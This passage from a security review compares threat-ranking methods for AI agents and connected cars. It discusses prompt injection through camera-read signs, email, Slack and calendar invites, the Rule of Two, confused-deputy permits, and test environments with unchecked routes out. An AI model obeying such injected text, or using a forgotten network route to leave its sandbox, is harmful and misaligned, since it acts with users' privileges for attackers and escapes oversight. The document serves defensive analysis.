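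On the delivery robot, the planner would receive only the dispatcher's instruction, and a quarantined vision model would answer questions such as "Is this number 14?" or "Is the path clear?" Text on a sign could then no longer add a request to open a compartment. If this reduced the camera text's score for complexity from 5 to 2, its product would fall from 80 to 32, below the task queue's 40. But a false house number could still make the vision model answer "yes" in the wrong place, and the robot would follow the branch that releases the lock. The lower score is justified only if someone checks what each answer can trigger.

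Liu and colleagues add that defences on a moving robot have to work within strict time limits. A fast local controller therefore has to keep handling pedestrian avoidance, without waiting for a planner or a policy check.

### Least privilege and human confirmation

Least privilege means giving a component only the permissions it needs for its task. It reduces physical authority and helps against accidents as well as attacks, as the read-only database did in the OpenClaw case. For one delivery, the robot's agent might have permission to open compartment two but not the other five. OpenAI advises organisations to use authorisation controls that still work when an agent is mistaken or misaligned, which rules out controls that are only instructions in the prompt.

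The permissions have to be specific. *Operationalizing CaMeL* describes an agent whose sandbox allows email. An injected instruction can still make the agent send confidential data in a plausible message, because the sandbox controls whether the agent can use email but not what it writes. Narrower permissions take more work to maintain and sometimes block useful actions that nobody anticipated.

Human confirmation keeps more of that flexibility, but people get used to approving requests. CaMeL's developers acknowledge this problem, since their design may ask the user to approve an unknown recipient. Willison expects people who see constant requests to end up saying "yes" to everything, and notes that even Troy Hunt, a security researcher, fell for a phishing attack when jet-lagged. The notification attack on Google's assistant didn't depend on the user being tired, because it hid the real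 question.

Human confirmation is more useful when it is rare and when ordinary software, rather than the model, writes the request from the exact tool call. A remote operator who sees "Release lock two at 40 High Street; the order is for 14 Mill Lane" can notice that the addresses differ and refuse.

### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta published its Agents Rule of Two in October 2025 as a way to decide when an agent can work without supervision. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

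- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should have human approval or another reliable check. Meta's example is an email assistant that reads a spam message with a hidden instruction to forward the user's inbox. The designer can remove A by accepting mail only from trusted senders, remove B by running the assistant without private data, or restrict C by requiring approval for messages to new recipients.

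An agent can also change configuration during a session. For example, it could browse the web without access to private data, then lose the ability to communicate before gaining that access. The order matters because text from the web stays in its prompt after the switch, so restoring communication later would complete the attack path.

Meta gives no measurements, so the rule can only be judged on its logic. Its main weakness is that it allows A and C together, because an agent that reads strangers' text and changes things can do harm without any private data. The delivery robot always has A because of its camera and C because it moves. If its motors don't count as a sensitive system, the rule lets it drive unsupervised, even though a stranger's sign might send it into traffic. If they do count, every trip needs supervision. Kellogg's colour rule avoids this ambiguity because it separates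 untrusted input from critical actions whether or not private data is involved.

The limit on sessions also needs to account for long-term memory. Meta defines a new session as one with a fresh context window, meaning an empty prompt. If the agent saves a stranger's text to memory and retrieves it the next day, the new session has untrustworthy input too, even though the agent hasn't visited a website or read an email.

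Meta acknowledges that some popular uses won't fit the rule, such as background tasks where human approval would be disruptive. It also says that the rule doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes, and that a compliant design can still fail if a user blindly confirms a warning. The last point is serious because human approval is the rule's main safeguard for agents that need all three properties.

### The gateway as a target

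One of Valasek and Miller's main recommendations was to separate a car's radio from its brakes, but they didn't expect this to solve the problem. Manufacturers would need years and a lot of money to redesign their networks. The separated units would still have to exchange some data through a gateway, which might become a single point of failure because an attacker could trick it or take it over.

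An agent's orchestrator is in the same position as the gateway because it receives text from many sources and can call the tools. The Slack demonstration tricked the orchestrator, without taking it over, into forwarding hostile text to an agent that trusted it. Multi-CaMeL's rule about instructions and data works like a better gateway filter.

An attacker could still take over the gateway, because the CaMeL interpreter is software and may have ordinary flaws. An attacker who could run code in it would control every tool and could ignore every policy. Even so, the interpreter is a better place for the checks than a language model, because engineers can test it and patch the flaws they find. They should keep it small and give it no permissions that the tools don't need. Independent limits, such as a speed cap in the motor controller, would still apply if the interpreter failed.

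### Valid credentials and the confused deputy

Signatures on CAN messages would stop an attacker who attached a rogue device to the network, but not one who had taken over a genuine unit and its keys. Signing the commands between the delivery robot and its server similarly stops an outsider from forging a command and, if each command carries a time limit or serial number, from replaying an old one. But if a sign causes the model to request an unlock, the server still gives that request a valid signature.

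This is an example of the confused-deputy problem, in which a program with legitimate permissions uses them on behalf of someone who doesn't have them. The name comes from a 1988 article by the computer scientist Norm Hardy. In his example, a compiler (a program that translates code) had permission to write to a system folder that also contained billing records. A user without access to those records specified the billing file as the output file, and the compiler overwrote it. The operating system allowed this because it checked only the compiler's permission.

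An injected agent is a deputy of this kind. McKerchar, in *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article for the security company Sophos, notes that the agent follows the attacker's instructions with the user's privileges and that the user never sees the attack. The attacker therefore doesn't need to steal a password. A lock that checks only whether the agent may open it is not enough, because the agent may open it for the customer but not for whoever wrote the sign.

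The usual remedy is to tie the permission to the request. When a customer places an order, the order system could issue a signed, single-use permit to open compartment two at number 14 within the next hour. The agent could pass the permit to the lock controller but couldn't change it or create another. An instruction on a sign to open compartment five would fail because no permit for it existed. A forged position, however, could still make a genuine permit work in the wrong street.

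## Do such rankings agree with each other and with real attacks?

When a company secures its highest-ranked interfaces first, it assumes that another analyst would have ranked them similarly and that attackers would do better against those interfaces than against the rest. Each assumption needs its own evidence, because analysts can agree and still be wrong. For example, Breier and Hou reviewed ten published hardware attacks, all of which worked, but any two analysts using the car standard's vector approach would rate all ten as very low in feasibility.

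### Why analysts disagree about feasibility

The attack-potential approach leaves much more to judgement. Engineers at a car-parts supplier ran into problems within months of the standard's publication, and *A supplier's perspective on threat analysis and risk assessment* (Greiner, Massierer and colleagues, 2022) discusses the standard's limits for rating attacks realistically and consistently. According to Breier and Hou's summary of the paper, the approach gave inconsistent results that often didn't reflect reality, and analysts understood the window of opportunity very differently. This account comes from daily work, so it is better evidence that the problem exists than of how large it is.

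One analyst could reasonably rate the window of opportunity for a Bluetooth attack between two moving cars as difficult (10 points), and another could rate it as easy (1 point). If the cars pass in opposite directions at 70 miles per hour each and Bluetooth reaches 10 metres, they are within range for about a third of a second. If the attacker follows the target at the same speed, they could be within range for an hour.

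*WOLVES* (Kamtam, Lu and colleagues, 2025) estimates an attacker's window of opportunity by simulating traffic instead of asking experts. Its case study has one attacker and one target on two UK motorways. Analysts who run the same simulation will agree, but they still have to choose the traffic, the radio range and the attacker's route.

Disagreement about the window can change a rating by more than one level. Breier and Hou's example of an electromagnetic pulse that disrupts a software check can receive any of the four ratings, depending on the points assigned. The attack needs no secret knowledge, so it always gets 0 points for that factor.

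| Attacker | Time | Expertise | Equipment | Window | Total | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attacker, own or spare unit | 17 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 27 | Very low |
| Follower, own or spare unit | 1 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 11 | High |
| Follower in a repair shop | 1 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 15 | Medium |
| Follower, someone else's car | 1 | 6 | 4 | 10 | 21 | Low |

The medium band is only six points wide and the low band five. The window alone can add 10 points, enough to move a follower's attack from high to low.

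The four rows describe different attackers, so two analysts who agree on all the facts could still give different ratings if they rate different attackers. Agreeing beforehand on which attacker to rate would remove this source of disagreement. Smart card evaluators already rate creating an attack separately from repeating it, which the car standard doesn't do. Breier and Hou's rule of rating a follower serves the same purpose, but they haven't measured whether it makes analysts more consistent. They leave a study with independent teams to future work.

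*PSP Framework* (2023) attributes misleading results to the standard's weights, which it says are fixed and can't be adapted to car networks. However, the weights are only examples, and a company may replace them. New weights could make the ratings fit the company's products better, but would also make them harder to compare with a supplier's ratings.

Some comparisons don't depend on the weights. Breier and Hou say that one attack path dominates another if it can cause at least the same damage and needs no more of any of the five factors. Reading a key through an open debugging port scores 0 for time, 3 for expertise and 0 for everything else. Extracting the same key by measuring the chip's power consumption scores 1 for time, 3 for expertise and 4 for equipment. The port attack dominates however many points the analyst gives each level. The standard's scale doesn't show this difference,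 because totals of 3 and 8 both count as high feasibility.

Dominance gives only a partial ranking. If one path takes longer and another needs better equipment, analysts still have to weigh time against equipment. But they can at least tell which parts of the order follow from the facts and which follow from their scoring.

### DefenseWeaver and the human experts

Software could also make the analysis more uniform. Yang and colleagues built DefenseWeaver, which uses language models to draft attack trees and risk ratings for the car standard. An analyst supplies a diagram of the system and a threat scenario with an entry point and a target. The program finds the routes from the entry point to the target and splits each into single components. One model writes possible attacks on each component, another joins them into a tree and checks that they fit together, and a third rates feasibility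 and impact.

DefenseWeaver was built on GPT-4. Yang and colleagues adapted it with 116 threat scenarios vetted by experts, which supplied training examples for the model that writes attack trees and reference scores for the rating model. Xiaomi's car business and the supplier United Automotive Electronic Systems use DefenseWeaver, which has generated more than 8,200 attack trees.

Yang and colleagues compared DefenseWeaver with people by asking seven security experts to draw attack trees for four car components, a drone and a ship's electronic chart system. The experts then scored DefenseWeaver's trees and each other's from 1 to 4 on five qualities.

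| Measure | DefenseWeaver | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Logical soundness | 3.62 | 3.43 |
| Lack of repetition | 3.67 | 3.70 |
| Novelty | 2.73 | 1.33 |
| Level of detail | 3.88 | 2.74 |
| Fit with the actual system | 3.71 | 2.58 |
| Minutes per tree | 0.43 | 36.12 |

The largest relative gain Yang and colleagues report is 105 percent, for novelty. On their scale, 1 means no new attack methods and 3 means two or three unexpected ones, so the gain is roughly two surprising attacks per tree. They also claim that DefenseWeaver matched or beat the experts on every quality in all six systems, but in their detailed results it scored lower than the experts for lack of repetition in three of them.

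Some human analysts included components that the system didn't have. Others treated two similar door controllers alike and missed a debugging connector that only one of the cars had on its gateway. DefenseWeaver probably fit the actual system better because it is better than human analysts at working through long lists of components.

But the scoring has weaknesses. All seven reviewers had drawn competing trees, and five had helped write the criteria. None scored their own trees, but the paper doesn't describe any attempt to hide which trees came from the software. The top score for detail also requires a concrete example, such as a catalogued software flaw, which a language model can easily add.

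More importantly for rankings, the study compared the quality of attack trees, not the order of the risks. It reports average scores, but not how far the experts differed on feasibility or whether DefenseWeaver's risk values matched theirs. Two companies that use the same tool may get similar results, but both sets of results will contain the tool's mistakes.

DefenseWeaver may combine steps incorrectly. For each factor, it uses the highest score of any step on the path. This makes sense for expertise, because an expert who can do the hardest step can usually do the others, but it makes less sense for time, which adds up across steps. Suppose an expert needs three weeks for each of two steps. With the standard's example values, DefenseWeaver would score the attack 4 for time and 6 for expertise, a total of 10, which is high feasibility. But the whole attack takes six weeks, which scores 17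 for time and brings the total to 23, or low feasibility.

DefenseWeaver also depends on people to supply the threat scenarios, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. If nobody supplies a scenario in which someone holds up a misleading sign, the system won't rate that attack.

### Which predictions did the tests check?

Unlike most developers of rating methods, Yang and colleagues tested DefenseWeaver's output on four real cars. They tried the attack paths rated at least medium for feasibility and reported 11 confirmed attacks, including one that unlocked a car by interfering with the signals that measure the owner's distance. The manufacturers and suppliers have since fixed the flaws.

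In two of the 11 cases, however, the testers connected to a debugging port but couldn't read the software because it was protected. The other nine attacks went further. The tests also can't show whether the ratings separate easy attacks from hard ones, because paths with low ratings weren't eligible for testing. In a separate example, DefenseWeaver rated 101 threat scenarios for one car network and gave 37 of them a risk value of 3 or more. A test of that ranking would have to include some of the 64 scenarios with lower values.

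The drone and ship examples are weaker still. DefenseWeaver found two known attacks on each system and suggested one more, but nobody ran the attacks for the study. Yang and colleagues had also based their system descriptions partly on the earlier research that reported the known attacks.

### The Jeep Cherokee attack

The best-known apparent success for a ranking involves the 2014 Jeep Cherokee, which Valasek and Miller placed first on their list of hackable cars. A year later, their *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle* (2015) described a remote attack on that model that gave them control of some of its physical functions.

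They entered through Uconnect, the car's entertainment and internet system, while the Wired journalist Andy Greenberg was driving. They tampered first with the air conditioning and windscreen wipers, then with the transmission, brakes and steering, according to Michigan Public's *Your car could be vulnerable to hacking* (2015). CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates responses to software flaws, noted that some Uconnect systems appeared to have services listening on Sprint's mobile network. An attacker needed access to that network but didn't have to be near the car. Fiat Chrysler offered a software fix, and a recall followed.

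The attack supports the reasoning behind the ranking, because it went from a wireless interface to the brakes, as Valasek and Miller had feared. It is much weaker evidence for the ranking itself, because the same two people chose the target and spent about a year probing it, according to Business Record's *How to hack a Jeep Cherokee*. Testing the order of the list would also have required someone to spend a year on the Dodge Viper or the Audi A8, which were near the bottom.

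The researchers' skills may also have influenced both the ranking and the attack. In the blog post *Remote survey paper (car hacking)*, Valasek (2014) wrote that "hackability" was based on the pair's previous experience as well as on attack surface and network structure. If their experience made them better at recognising one kind of weakness, it probably made them better at exploiting it too. *Cyber security experts name most hackable cars* (2014), by contrast, describes the ranking's criteria as an objective set of measures that consumers could use to compare cars.

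### Ten hardware attacks in hindsight

The ten attacks Breier and Hou describe, published between 2008 and 2025, come from several research groups, so they don't depend on one team's choice of target. In seven, the researchers got in through a debugging, programming, boot, diagnostic or update mechanism. Two of those seven used an interface that was already accessible, and the other five caused a fault that defeated a check. In one of those five, the researchers disturbed the voltage of an instrument cluster about 300,000 times over three days to extract its software. The other three attacks recovered secret keys by measuring side effects of encryption, such as power consumption.

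This pattern is a reason to check ports and update routines before paying for laboratory tests of encryption. Breier and Hou recommend listing which secrets several units share and which interfaces remain open in finished products. They say these lists alone would have revealed a weakness in four of the ten cases.

Breier and Hou's full method would have required evidence of resistance in all ten cases, assuming at least major impact, but so would a rule that required it for every component. Because all the attacks succeeded, the review can show whether a method misses dangerous paths, but not whether it flags harmless ones. Breier and Hou acknowledge this and also warn about hindsight, since they knew how each attack had worked when they applied their method.

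The cases are also demonstrations on hardware the researchers possessed. They are good evidence that the attacks were possible, but not of how often criminals used them.

### Google's assistant and assumed isolation

The later attacks on Google's assistant are a rough test of Nassi, Cohen and Yair's ranking of 14 threats to it. Yair's notification attack fits the ranking because it opened windows, which they had placed in the top category. But Yair had helped write the ranking before choosing what to attack, as Valasek and Miller had done with the Jeep.

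Miggo's calendar attack is more informative because a different company carried it out, although its researchers may have known about the earlier work. The ranking correctly rated invitations as an easy way in and the theft of meeting details as a very high risk, but it underrated the new calendar event that the attack used to send the details out. An operator who fixed every threat rated "high" or worse, one at a time, could still have left attackers able to extract data this way.

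An analyst who relied on the word "sandbox" in Van hamme and colleagues' OpenClaw case would likewise have overlooked the messaging tool outside the sandbox and rated the agent as less connected than it was. A team testing an agent may make a similar mistake if it believes the test environment is cut off from the internet and gives outside systems a low reachability rating. A forgotten network route or a tool that runs elsewhere would make that rating wrong, and the error would matter most for an agent that is good at finding such openings. An analyst following Breier and Hou's rule for untested hardware would treat a test environment as connected until someone had checked every route out of it.

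### What a proper test would need

To measure agreement, several teams would have to rate the same system from the same documents without consulting each other. Counting identical ratings isn't enough, because analysts who call nearly everything "very low" will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic for this purpose, corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

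Suppose two analysts each rate 100 attack paths, and each rates 70 as very low and 10 at each of the other three levels. They would agree on 52 percent of the paths by chance (0.7² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.52). If they actually agree on 70 percent, κ is (0.70 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.38, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Analysts should also record their reasons, since identical ratings may rest on different assumptions about the attacker.

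To test whether a ranking predicts attacks, researchers would have to publish it first and then let independent attackers spend equal time on high-ranked and low-ranked targets. Even a large difference might not be conclusive. If attackers broke into eight of ten high-ranked cars and three of ten low-ranked ones, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about 3.5 percent of the time. At a year of work per car, this test would take 20 years of work by a two-person team, so a realistic study would need a shorter time limit or targets that take less time to attack.

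Such a study would measure which attacks work when someone tries them, not whether anyone would try them. The CVSS exploitability formula doesn't have a term for an attacker's motive or expected profit. To find out whether its scores still predict exploitation, researchers would have to compare flaws that attackers had used with similar flaws that they hadn't. That comparison needs records of real attacks, and Kamtam and colleagues say that historical data on security incidents involving connected vehicles isn't readily available.

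A useful incident report for an AI system would identify the interface the attack came through, who the owner thought could reach it, and any rating it had already received. It would also include the model version and the safeguards in use, because an update can change whether an attack works. Researchers would need the same details for comparable systems that nobody had broken into, along with the number of failed attempts.

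Tests on the delivery robot would be cheaper than tests on cars. Its operator could give independent testers a week to attack the camera text, which ranked first among the robot's six interfaces, and a week to attack the map updates, which ranked near the bottom. The testers would have to repeat each attack many times, because a model may follow a sign's instructions on one trip but not on the next.
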